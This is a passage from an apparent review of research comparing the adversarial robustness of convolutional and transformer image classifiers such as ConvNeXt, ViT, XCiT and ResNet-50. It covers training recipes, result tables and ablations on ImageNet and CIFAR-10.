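| PoolFormer-M12 | 22 | 34.08 | 34.72 | 32.10 | 36.04 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 25 | 35.51 | Not tried | 35.60 | Not tried |

For ResNet-50, the customary recipe is the one from Bai and colleagues, with SGD and light augmentation.

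With heavy augmentation, ConvNeXt-T did no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes, even with epsilon warm-up. Singh and colleagues also failed to train a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation. With the light recipe, ConvNeXt-T reached 44.44%, 2.7 points above XCiT-S12 and 6.5 above DeiT-S.

ConvNeXt-T's slightly larger size probably explains little of its lead over XCiT-S12. XCiT-M12, which has 46 million parameters, scored 45.24% with the light recipe, about 3.5 points higher than XCiT-S12, which has 20 million fewer parameters. At that rate, the 3 million extra parameters in ConvNeXt-T would add about half a point. ConvNeXt-T also needs slightly less computation per image than XCiT-S12 or DeiT-S.

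The result is more impressive because Debenedetti and colleagues found the recipe by searching on a transformer and made no separate search for ConvNeXt. They say a recipe tailored to ConvNeXt might improve the result further. Singh and colleagues later reached 46.5% with the same network, using a different recipe and fewer passes through the network during adversarial training, but they started from pretrained weights.

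Debenedetti and colleagues call the ConvNeXt-T result state of the art, but they treat it mainly as evidence that their recipe generalizes. Their abstract describes the success of transformers and doesn't mention ConvNeXt. Yet the convolutional network comes first in the study's closest approach to a matched comparison, in which ConvNeXt-T, XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S share the data, optimizer, augmentation, weight decay and training attack. The match isn't perfect, because they used larger batches for some networks and scaled the learning rate to fit, but it is much closer than in the comparison with ResNet-50.

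The table also shows that the ranking can depend on which shared recipe is used. With the customary recipe, the first four networks rank PoolFormer-M12, DeiT-S, XCiT-S12, ConvNeXt-T. The light recipe reverses this order, under $\ell_2$ attacks as well. Both comparisons give every network nearly the same settings, apart from a lower weight decay for PoolFormer-M12, which collapsed at 0.5 in the $\ell_\infty$ experiment. The light recipe is the better guide to what the networks can do, because all four score higher with it, but it may still suit some of them better than others.

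Under $\ell_2$ attacks, ConvNeXt-T leads XCiT-S12 by 1.5 points, about one and a half standard errors. DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 0.6 points, effectively a tie, even though DeiT-S had the tuned recipe. Singh and colleagues also tested the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks against $\ell_2$ perturbations with a budget of 2. XCiT-S12 scored 46.20% and ConvNeXt-T scored 45.32%, a difference again within the sampling error.

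### The convolution layers in XCiT

XCiT-S12 is a transformer with some convolutional layers. DeiT-S cuts the image into patches in a single step, but XCiT-S12 does this gradually with a convolutional stem, a short stack of convolution layers. The stem's four layers of 3×3 filters each halve the width and height of the grid, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and finally 14.

More convolutions follow in the main part of the network. XCiT uses a modified attention that compares features instead of patches. If $\hat{Q}$ and $\hat{K}$ are the queries and keys after scaling and $\tau$ is a learned constant, the layer computes

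$$V \cdot \text{softmax}\!\left(\hat{K}^{\top}\hat{Q}/\tau\right).$$

The softmax now gives a table of weights between features, and the layer applies the same table to every patch. Each patch's output mixes that patch's own features, and other patches affect it only through the shared weights. El-Nouby and colleagues added two 3×3 convolution layers after each attention step to let neighbouring patches exchange information directly. These layers are depthwise, meaning each filter works on one feature at a time. XCiT-S12 has twelve such steps, so counting the stem, it has 28 convolution layers. Near the end, a class token gathers information from all the patches through more conventional attention.

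El-Nouby and colleagues found that both convolution and attention contribute to XCiT's accuracy in ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.1% when they replaced the stem with a single linear step, to 80.8% when they removed the convolutions between patches, and to 75.9% when they removed the modified attention.

Debenedetti and colleagues describe XCiT-S12's convolution layers in an appendix but don't report adversarial training without them, so it's unclear how much those layers contribute to its 3.9-point lead over DeiT-S. XCiT-S12's 6-point lead over ResNet-50 is also weak evidence that attention is better than convolution, because XCiT-S12 uses both. DeiT-S represents transformers better, and its lead over ResNet-50 is much smaller.

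### Why light augmentation might help

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adding heavy augmentation to the training attack uses up the network's capacity without improving generalization enough to compensate. They also propose a more specific mechanism involving the attack's strength.

Debenedetti and colleagues hypothesize that the light recipe keeps few-step attacks close to full strength throughout training, so the network doesn't train on examples that are too easy. To test this, they compared the loss after $k$ steps of PGD with the loss after 200 steps:

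$$d_k = \frac{L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y) - L(\theta, x+\delta_{200}, y)}{L(\theta, x+\delta_{200}, y)},$$

where $\delta_k$ is the perturbation after $k$ steps. A value of zero means the short attack is as strong as the long one, and −0.2 means it reaches a loss 20% lower. They first checked on 32 images that 200 steps is a sensible reference. The loss had levelled off by about 100 steps, and runs from 20 random starting points ended at very similar values.

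They then measured $d_k$ on all 50,000 validation images at intervals during training, for attacks of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps. Single-step attacks came closer to full strength against XCiT-S12 with the light recipe than against the GELU ResNet-50, and they were also highly effective against ConvNeXt-T. Against XCiT-S12 with the customary recipe plus epsilon warm-up, they were very weak, even weaker than against ResNet-50. The two best networks had the strongest training attacks, as the hypothesis predicts.

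Other results support this. XCiT-L12, the largest version they trained, reached only 43.78% robust accuracy with a single-step training attack, less than the smaller XCiT-M12. With two steps it reached 47.60%, so a stronger training attack can raise robust accuracy. For a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues found that a second step added only 1.1 points. The gain may be small because single-step attacks on ConvNeXt are already effective.

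But the measurements don't establish that effective attacks caused the gain from light augmentation. Causation could run the other way, because a network whose loss changes smoothly around each image may be harder to fool and easier to attack efficiently in one step. The two XCiT-S12 runs differed in weight decay as well as augmentation, so the difference in attack strength can't be attributed to augmentation alone.

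A software bug also weakens the comparison with ResNet-50. To save computing time, Debenedetti and colleagues made these measurements on hardware where the bug forced them to leave the networks in training mode. In that mode, batch normalization rescales values using the current batch of images instead of averages stored during training. ResNet-50 uses batch normalization throughout and ConvNeXt doesn't use it at all, so the bug could have affected them differently. Citing earlier work, the researchers expected little effect on robustness. Comparing the two recipes on XCiT-S12 is safer because the architecture is the same.

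Training XCiT-S12 with heavy augmentation and a stronger attack, such as ten PGD steps, would directly test whether weak training attacks are the problem. If they are, the model should recover most of the 9.4 points lost to heavy augmentation. If it doesn't, the simpler explanation, that the images are too hard to learn from, would look more likely. Debenedetti and colleagues don't report this experiment.

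## ConvNeXt against ViT under a series of shared recipes

ConvNeXt-T ranked ahead of the transformers under Debenedetti and colleagues' light recipe but last under the customary one, so one shared recipe isn't enough to rank two networks. Singh and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-T with ViT-S under four shared recipes, each with two versions of the networks' opening layers. ConvNeXt-T was more robust to the training attack in seven of the eight comparisons, but its lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.3 points. Against types of attack not used in training, the ranking was less consistent, and among the largest models the ViT was clearly ahead.

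### The networks and the recipes

ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S (the same network as DeiT-S) differ in two main ways. ConvNeXt-T combines information from different positions by convolution and shrinks its grid of positions in stages, as a ResNet does. ViT-S uses self-attention and keeps the same 14×14 grid throughout. Either difference could explain a gap in robustness between the two networks.

To help separate the two, Singh and colleagues added Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. Like ViT-S, it cuts the image into 16×16 patches and passes them through a series of identical blocks, but the blocks use depthwise convolution instead of attention. A gap between this network and ViT-S therefore mostly reflects the difference between convolution and attention, while a gap between it and ConvNeXt-T mostly reflects the layout. All three need similar computation per image, but ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters and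 the other two have about 22 million.

The four recipes build on one another:

1. Random start: 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, with random crops as the only augmentation.
2. Ordinary pretraining: the same, but starting from a network that has already completed ordinary training on ImageNet-1k.
3. Heavy augmentation: the same again, with RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and Random Erasing.
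4. Long training: 300 epochs instead of 50.

Every run used AdamW, a cosine schedule, and the same peak learning rate and weight decay. All runs trained against two-step APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, at 4/255.

The two networks' training is most closely matched when both start from random weights. For the other recipes, Singh and colleagues mostly took the starting weights from public checkpoints, whose makers had trained each design with its own settings. The shared settings may also suit ConvNeXt slightly better, because the weight decay, label smoothing and augmentation follow the values its designers used. But a tenfold lower weight decay didn't help either network.

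### Results under the training attack

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 images. "Patches" marks the standard versions of the networks, and "convolutional stem" marks versions with a stem like the one in XCiT-S12.

| Opening layers | Recipe | ConvNeXt-T (%) | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S (%) | ViT-S (%) | ConvNeXt-T minus ViT-S (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | Random start | 37.1 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 5.3 |
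| Patches | Ordinary pretraining | 41.6 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 2.5 |
| Patches | Heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 38.5 | 39.2 | 7.3 |
| Patches | Long training | 48.6 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 4.6 |
| Convolutional stem | Random start | 37.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Convolutional stem | Ordinary pretraining | 42.2 | 41.8 | 44.3 | −2.1 |
| Convolutional stem | Heavy augmentation | 47.5 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 3.5 |
| Convolutional stem | Long training | 49.5 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 1.4 |

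With 5,000 images, the standard error of a difference is about one percentage point. Singh and colleagues report one result per setting, so variation between training runs adds an unknown amount of error. Repeating the runs would have taken much more computation, and the project already used about 20,000 GPU hours.

The recipe changes helped the two networks by very different amounts. Ordinary pretraining raised ViT-S by 7.3 points with patches and 9.9 with the stem, but ConvNeXt-T by only about 4.5. Heavy augmentation then added about 5 points to ConvNeXt-T and almost nothing to ViT-S. Long training added 4 to 5 points to ViT-S and 2 to ConvNeXt-T.

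Singh and colleagues attribute this to the isotropic layout, in which the grid stays the same size throughout the network. Isotropic networks are known to be harder to train, so a good initialization helps them more, and they need more epochs before they benefit from heavy augmentation. The results for Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has no attention, support this. With patches, it gained 7.2 points from ordinary pretraining, lost 0.4 from heavy augmentation and gained 5.7 from long training, much like ViT-S.

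ViT-S leads in only one comparison, with ordinary pretraining and a convolutional stem. The lead of 2.1 points is about two standard errors, and it seems to depend on unusually weak augmentation. When Singh and colleagues added mirror images and colour changes to the random crops, as in the light recipe, ConvNeXt-T rose from 42.2% to 45.3% and ViT-S fell from 44.3% to 43.6%, which put ConvNeXt-T ahead by 1.7 points.

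The same runs allow a rough comparison of separately tuned networks. With a stem and whichever augmentation worked best for each network at 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-T leads ViT-S by 47.5% to 44.3%. At 300 epochs, Singh and colleagues report results only with heavy augmentation. Heavy augmentation hadn't helped ViT-S at 50 epochs, so ViT-S might have done as well or better with lighter augmentation at 300 epochs.

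ConvNeXt-T's extra parameters may also account for some of its lead. With a stem, heavy augmentation and 50 epochs, ViT-M, which has 17 million more parameters than ViT-S, scored 48.8%, which was 4.8 points higher. At that rate, ConvNeXt-T's 6 million extra parameters would add about 1.7 points, more than its final lead of 1.4. This estimate is crude because ViT-M's pretrained weights came from a newer training procedure.

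### Attention and layout

With patches, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ViT-S stay within 0.7 points of each other under all four recipes, so replacing attention with convolution in this layout makes little difference to robustness at 4/255.

ConvNeXt-T also leads Isotropic ConvNeXt-S by 5.4, 2.7, 8.0 and 4.4 points under the four recipes, nearly the same as its lead over ViT-S. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S is convolutional too, so the rest of ConvNeXt-T's design, including its shrinking grid, finer 4×4 patches and larger size, explains the lead better than convolution does. The ARES-Bench results fit this, because Swin-B, a transformer with a shrinking grid, tied with ConvNeXt-B and beat ViT-B.

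With convolutional stems, ViT-S leads Isotropic ConvNeXt-S in all four comparisons, by 0.9, 2.5, 1.9 and 2.2 points. Two of these differences are more than two standard errors. This is some evidence that attention does slightly better than convolution in this layout when the opening layers are convolutional, but the four results aren't independent. They use the same test images, and three of them start from the same pretrained weights.

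### What the convolutional stem changes

The stem for ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has four layers, as in XCiT-S12. ConvNeXt-T already starts from small patches, so its stem needs only two. Both stems use overlapping 3×3 filters. They increase the parameter count by 3% and computation by 8% for ViT-S, and by 0.1% and 3% for ConvNeXt-T.

The stem added 2.6 to 5.2 points to ViT-S, depending on the recipe, but at most 1 point to ConvNeXt-T, so the gap between them narrows. Because ViT-S with the stem contains convolutions, a near-tie between the versions with stems doesn't show that a pure transformer can match ConvNeXt-T.

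Extra training explains little of the gain from the stems. No pretrained networks with these stems existed, so Singh and colleagues attached a randomly initialized stem to each pretrained network and gave the whole network another 100 epochs of ordinary training, which the versions with patches didn't get. But the stem also helped with the random start, where neither version had any pretraining. It helped again when Singh and colleagues skipped the 100 epochs and went straight to adversarial training with heavy augmentation. ViT-S then scored 43.3% with the untrained stem and 39.2% with patches.

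*Robust Principles* includes an independent test with ResNet-50, at a training budget of 4/255. The standard network scored 30.6% under PGD-10. Cutting the image into 4×4 patches raised this to 31.7%, while keeping the convolutional opening layer but removing the pooling step after it gave 33.1%. Increasing the overlap between patches raised accuracy steadily, up to 33.2%. Overlap therefore seems to help in itself, at least against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the only kind tested.

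### Starting from an ordinary network

A network with ordinary training is a good starting point for adversarial training, even though it has almost no robustness at 4/255. Singh and colleagues argue that adversarial training on ImageNet is hard to optimize and can fail completely, and that a network which already classifies clean images well gets through the early epochs more easily. The pretraining uses no images beyond ImageNet-1k, and it also made heavy augmentation possible for ConvNeXt-T.

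Starting from an ordinary pretrained network is less reliable when the network also has to learn a new task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained such networks on five smaller datasets. On a dataset of aircraft types, with a constant budget of 4/255, ConvNeXt reached only 7.6% clean accuracy and ViT 6.4%. Swin and ResNet-50 did about as badly. The same method worked much better on Caltech, which has more varied objects, and ConvNeXt reached 83.3% there.

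Ngnawé and colleagues found that the perturbations delay learning of the new classes. In one set of runs at 4/255, validation accuracy didn't begin to rise until about epoch 10 on Caltech and after epoch 30 on the aircraft dataset. They therefore begin training without perturbations and then raise the budget linearly to its full value. On the aircraft dataset, this raised ConvNeXt's clean accuracy to 78.4% and its robust accuracy from 4.5% to 38.0%. ViT's robust accuracy rose from 2.8% to 13.2%.

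The networks that Singh and colleagues trained already knew the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is probably why a constant budget worked for them.

### Larger networks

ConvNeXt-B has 88.6 million parameters and ViT-B has 86.6 million, so size can't explain a gap between them. After 50 epochs with ordinary pretraining and heavy augmentation, ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B 54.3% to 50.0% with patches and 54.4% to 52.6% with stems. After 250 epochs with stems, it led 56.14% to 54.66%.

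ConvNeXt's final lead of 1.5 points is about the same as its lead at the smaller size. Each lead is only about one and a half standard errors, so either could be due to chance. Together they suggest that ConvNeXt has a small advantage when both networks have a stem.

The gap was similar in two further tests. After 25 more epochs of adversarial training at 8/255, ConvNeXt-T with a stem was 29.6% accurate against attacks of that size, and ViT-S with a stem was 28.2% accurate. Singh and colleagues also tested the networks on larger images than they had trained on. Accuracy rose, even though an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change more pixels by the same amount in a larger image. When each network was tested at its best image size, ConvNeXt led ViT by 1.5 points at both network sizes.

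### Attacks that the networks had not trained against

All these networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Singh and colleagues also tested them with two other limits on the perturbation $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le 2, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i| \le 75,$$

with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. An attacker who spread the $\ell_2$ budget evenly could change each value by only $2/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 1.3/255, which is well within the training budget. The new danger comes from concentrating the change. With the $\ell_1$ budget, for example, an attacker could change 75 values across their whole range and leave the rest alone.

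The next table shows the two networks that tied in Bai and colleagues' experiment, followed by pairs of networks from Singh and colleagues after their longest training. Accuracies were measured under AutoAttack, again on 5,000 images.

| Network | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 (%) | $\ell_2$, budget 2 (%) | $\ell_1$, budget 75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU, from Bai and colleagues | 35.54 | 18.16 | 3.90 |
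| DeiT-S, from Bai and colleagues | 36.56 | 41.40 | 21.82 |
| ConvNeXt-T with patches | 48.60 | 38.02 | 14.88 |
| ViT-S with patches | 44.04 | 37.52 | 15.12 |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 49.46 | 48.42 | 24.52 |
| ViT-S with stem | 48.08 | 50.40 | 26.68 |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | 56.14 | 49.12 | 23.34 |
| ViT-B with stem | 54.66 | 56.30 | 32.06 |

The best-known tie in this literature, between DeiT-S and ResNet-50, doesn't extend to other threat models. DeiT-S leads by 23 points under $\ell_2$ attacks and 18 under $\ell_1$, far more than sampling error could produce.

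Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, had already found similar gaps between the same two models on 1,000 images. They also tested other attacks. When the attacker could change any 100 pixels freely, DeiT-S kept 24.5% accuracy and ResNet-50 5.7%. The figures were 25.8% and 19.7% with a frame two pixels wide around the image, and 21.4% and 14.5% with an optimized 16×16 patch. The ranking under patch attacks is the reverse of the one in *Patch-Fool*, so it evidently depends on the models and the attack.

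ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S show no comparable gap. With patches they are level under both new attacks, and with stems ViT-S leads by about 2 points. Attention doesn't seem to be the reason for that lead, because Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with a stem scored 49.2% under $\ell_2$ and 27.8% under $\ell_1$, slightly behind ViT-S under one and slightly ahead under the other.

These rankings also change with the recipe. When both models split the image into patches and started from random weights, ViT-S led ConvNeXt-T by 6.6 points under $\ell_2$. After ordinary pretraining, ConvNeXt-T led by 7.9 points.

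The largest networks differ more. ViT-B leads ConvNeXt-B by 4.3 points under $\ell_2$ and 6.4 under $\ell_1$ after 50 epochs of training, and by 7.2 and 8.7 after 250. The additional 200 epochs raised ViT-B's $\ell_2$ accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered ConvNeXt-B's by 0.9, although both became more robust to the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Singh and colleagues report no Isotropic ConvNeXt of this size, so their results can't show whether attention or layout is responsible for the gap.

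### Where the 23-point gap comes from

Heavy augmentation could explain the gap, because only DeiT-S was trained with it. The optimizer and schedule also differed, but Croce and Hein's results make those unlikely explanations. They retrained the GELU ResNet-50 with AdamW, a cosine schedule, ordinary pretrained weights and two attack steps. It reached 18.9% under $\ell_2$ and 3.9% under $\ell_1$, still far below DeiT-S.

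But Croce and Hein used only light augmentation, so their run does not rule out that explanation. Testing it directly would require adversarially training a ResNet-50 with heavy augmentation, which Bai and colleagues had found very unstable.

Indirect evidence from the ablation by Singh and colleagues suggests that heavy augmentation might explain around 5 of the 23 points, but probably not most of them. Across their six designs, adding heavy augmentation changed $\ell_2$ accuracy by between −4.3 and +5.4 points. ViT-S with patches, trained from random weights with random crops as the only augmentation, still scored 35.5% under $\ell_2$ and 15.1% under $\ell_1$.

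The opening layers of ResNet-50 seem to be a bigger cause. Croce and Hein changed parts of ResNet-50 separately and in combination, and trained every version with the same 16-epoch recipe, again only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

| Version of ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 (%) | $\ell_2$, budget 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with ReLU | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| GELU | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| Patches | 27.4 | 35.4 |
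| GELU and patches | 33.4 | 37.6 |

Cutting the image into patches more than doubled $\ell_2$ accuracy and left $\ell_\infty$ accuracy about the same. The 18.7-point gain equals most of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, and it required neither attention nor a change in augmentation. GELU, which had brought the two networks level under $\ell_\infty$, didn't help under $\ell_2$ on its own.

Croce and Hein conjecture that patches help by reducing the number of dimensions that the rest of the network has to deal with. For a perturbation with $d$ values,

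$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty ,$$

so the two norms can differ less when $d$ is small. Training against one kind of attack should then protect better against the other. They think it matters that each patch covers a separate part of the image.

The later results on stems are hard to reconcile with that last point. When Singh and colleagues replaced the separate patches in ConvNeXt-T with overlapping filters, $\ell_2$ accuracy with the random start rose from 28.9% to 40.2%. Filter size may matter more than overlap. Among the two-layer stems they tried with heavy augmentation, $\ell_2$ accuracy was 38.8% with 7×7 filters in the first layer, 44.2% with 5×5 and 47.8% with 3×3. ResNet-50 opens with 7×7 filters followed by a pooling step, so patches and small filters could both be improvements on its stem.

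The pooling step is another possible cause. *RobArch* (2023) describes a ResNet-50 without this step, with a wider opening layer and several other changes. Singh and colleagues found that this network scored 39.9% under $\ell_2$, close to DeiT-S. They call the reason for the stem's effect an open question.

Small changes can shift all these $\ell_2$ figures considerably, so they call for some caution. When Croce and Hein turned their modified ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt step by step, one change to the block design lowered $\ell_2$ accuracy from 39.3% to 28.9%, and the next raised it to 37.0%. Training can matter as much. ConvNeXt-T with patches scored 28.9% when Singh and colleagues trained it from random initialization, while the version that Debenedetti and colleagues trained with the light recipe scored 45.3%. Some untried recipe might still make the standard ResNet-50 much more robust to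 $\ell_2$ attacks.

### The authors' verdict

Singh and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner between ViT and ConvNeXt". They recommend ConvNeXt with a stem for robustness to the attack used in training, and ViT with a stem for robustness to other attacks. They also note that ConvNeXt is much easier to train than ViT at small sizes. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, reports the same strengths but doesn't give the size of the gaps. For the small networks, both advantages are only 1 to 2 points, and the evidence for larger advantages comes mainly from a single pair, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B.

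ViT's advantage also concerns how well $\ell_\infty$ training carries over to other attacks. A practitioner who expects $\ell_2$ attacks can train against them directly, which may change the ranking. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained against $\ell_2$ attacks with the light recipe, ConvNeXt-T scored 5 points higher than DeiT-S.

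## Comparisons on CIFAR-10 and other small datasets

Adversarial training is slow, so much of the research on it uses CIFAR-10, whose colour images are only 32×32 pixels and fall into ten classes. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks mostly resist the attack used in training better than transformers, but in a comparison of 20 architectures, many of the transformers did better against other attacks. Both results depend heavily on patch size, pretraining and the rest of the training setup.

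### Twenty architectures with one recipe

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained six convolutional networks, twelve networks with attention, and two, MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer, that have neither attention nor a ResNet-like design. Several of these researchers had also worked on RobustART. A different Liu led ARES-Bench.

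On CIFAR-10, every network trained for 100 epochs with AdamW, a cosine schedule, the same weight decay and AutoAugment, which applies distortions chosen by an automated search. The training attack took 15 PGD steps at 8/255, the usual budget for this dataset. The *Appendix* by Liu, Tang and colleagues gives one exception to the shared settings, a learning rate of 0.001 for convolutional networks and 0.00025 for some transformers. The settings still match more closely than in most ImageNet studies. The networks ranged from 0.7 to 56 million parameters, because forcing them to be the same size made training collapse.

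Liu, Tang and colleagues tested each network with AutoAttack at the training budget, and with PGD under an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 40. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack. The first six rows below show the three pairs they matched by size, and the last two show the networks with the best worst-case accuracy.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ (%) | PGD, $\ell_2$ (%) | PGD, $\ell_1$ (%) | Worst case (%) |
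|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 9.1 | 87.1 | 42.7 | 15.1 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| ViT | 9.8 | 78.8 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
| ResNet | 23.5 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| ViTAE | 23.2 | 75.4 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 40.0 | 28.1 |
| DenseNet | 1.1 | 83.2 | 44.0 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 19.5 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.7 | 62.9 | 31.8 | 29.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| PVTv2 | 12.4 | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| CoAtNet | 17.0 | 77.7 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 42.3 | 32.2 |

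In each pair, the convolutional network scores 5 to 12 points higher than the transformer against the attack used in training, but 7 to 26 points lower against the two unseen attacks. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so sampling error is below one point. Liu, Tang and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks, especially ResNets, overfit to the attack used in training, while transformers often generalize better.

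Some networks with attention were less robust than a convolutional one. VGG, an old convolutional design, had a worst-case accuracy of 25.3%, higher than six of the twelve networks with attention, including Swin. CvT, which has attention, had the lowest, at 8.8%.

The worst-case ranking also depends on the chosen budgets. The $\ell_2$ budget, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, allows a change of about 6.9/255 to each, which is nearly the whole training budget. In the ImageNet tests by Singh and colleagues, it allowed only 1.3/255. With smaller $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets, the $\ell_\infty$ attack would determine more of the worst-case score, and convolutional networks would rank higher. The unseen attacks used only PGD, which overstated $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by 7 to 11 points compared with AutoAttack, so the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ scores are probably too high too.

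PVTv2, a transformer whose token grid shrinks in stages, had the highest worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 224×224 pixels. It also came first when Liu, Tang and colleagues switched to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. With TRADES, however, its lead over ResNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 19 points to 14.

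The convolutional results are much less stable. On Imagenette, ResNet-50 scored 54.3% under AutoAttack and 0.2% in the worst case, while WideResNet-50-2, the same design with wider layers, scored 46.7% and 42.5%. Liu, Tang and colleagues then retrained four networks with AutoAugment and a gradual increase in attack strength. WideResNet's AutoAttack score rose to 59.6%, but its worst-case accuracy fell to 5.7%. This fits the idea that a ResNet can become more robust to the attack it was trained on while becoming less robust to others. The change in training recipe lowered WideResNet's worst-case score by 37 points, more than the gap between PVTv2 and ResNet on CIFAR-10.

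### Weight sparsity as the explanation

Liu, Tang and colleagues attribute the better generalization to sparse weights, meaning that many weights are close to zero. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. A class with low complexity has a smaller possible gap between training and test performance. Take linear classifiers whose weights have an $\ell_p$ norm of at most $\Theta$. Earlier work bounds their complexity under attack, $\hat{R}$, in terms of their ordinary complexity, $R$:

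$$\hat{R} \le R + \epsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input values and $n$ the number of training images. With $p = 2$, the factor $d^{1-1/p}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. With $p = 1$ it is 1, so the bound no longer grows with image size. Limiting the $\ell_1$ norm tends to push weights to zero, which is why they connect a low bound with sparsity. They derive a similar bound for a simplified transformer with one attention layer, which they treat as roughly linear, and one feed-forward layer.

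After training, 63% of PVTv2's weights and 65% of ViT's were smaller than 1% of the network's largest weight, compared with only 15% of ResNet's. Within CoAtNet, which combines convolution and attention, the attention weights were the sparsest and the convolution weights the least sparse.

But the theory doesn't explain ResNet's problem with new kinds of perturbation, because its bound concerns new images under a single kind. WideResNet resisted PGD on 58.0% of its training images and 55.2% of the test images, so it showed little of the ordinary overfitting that Rademacher complexity describes.

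The correlation is also loose. BoTNet had the highest share of small weights, 0.77, but a worst-case accuracy of 23.2%. VGG had a lower share than ResNet, but its worst-case accuracy was 11 points higher. Across the 19 networks with a reported share, the rank correlation between that share and worst-case accuracy works out to about 0.66, and part of that may reflect other differences between transformers and convolutional networks.

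Changing sparsity directly had small effects. An $\ell_1$ penalty on ResNet's weights raised its worst-case accuracy by about 2 points. Removing weight decay, which made the transformers' weights less sparse, lowered PVTv2's by 0.5 points and CoAtNet's by 2.0. Sparsity may contribute, but these experiments leave most of the gap unexplained.

### Attention and patch size

CoAtNet allows a more direct test of attention, because each of its last three stages can use either attention or convolution. Worst-case accuracy was 30.3% with attention in all three stages and 27.6% with convolution throughout. A version with attention in just one stage scored 26.7%, lower than the version with none.

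Attention added less than 3 points to CoAtNet's score. The fully convolutional CoAtNet scored almost twice as high as ResNet and beat all six convolutional networks in the main comparison. So about 13 of the 16 points between ResNet and the CoAtNet with the most attention must come from something else in the design or its training. The results for MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer support this, since neither has attention and both scored about 27%.

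Patch size had a much larger effect. Liu, Tang and colleagues retrained PVTv2 with smaller patches, leaving its attention in place.

| Network | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ (%) | PGD, $\ell_2$ (%) | PGD, $\ell_1$ (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2, 4×4 patches | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| PVTv2, 2×2 patches | 83.8 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 39.6 | 31.2 |
| PVTv2, single pixels | 87.5 | 46.6 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
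| ResNet | 87.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |

With single-pixel patches, PVTv2 performs much more like a ResNet. It slightly beats ResNet under the attack used in training but loses most of its advantage under the others. ViT's worst-case accuracy also fell as its patches shrank, from 30.7% with 8×8 patches to 23.8% with 2×2. Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest that small patches make the network rely on neighbouring pixels, as convolution does, so it fits the fine texture of the training perturbations.

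Croce and Hein found a matching effect in a convolutional network on ImageNet, where cutting the image into patches more than doubled ResNet-50's $\ell_2$ accuracy. Liu, Tang and colleagues don't report the obvious experiment for CIFAR-10, a ResNet with 4×4 patches. Until someone runs it, coarse patches explain the transformers' results at least as well as attention does.

### Pretrained transformers

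Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, looked for the best way to train transformers adversarially on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Their standard recipe took networks with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-1k and trained them with SGD for 40 epochs, using ten PGD steps at 8/255.

Pretraining mattered most, raising ViT-B's AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points on average. When trained from random weights, ViT-B correctly classified only about 30% of its training images under attack, so it was underfitting even on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

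ViT-B and DeiT-S also needed gradient clipping in this setup, which shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a limit. Without clipping, the gradients exploded early in training, and both models ended at 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. With it, they reached 48.3% and 47.3%. Swin-B gained 0.4 points from clipping and ResNet-50 gained 0.2. ViT-B and DeiT-S may have needed clipping partly because of the large initial learning rate of 0.1, which Mo and colleagues kept fixed in this test.

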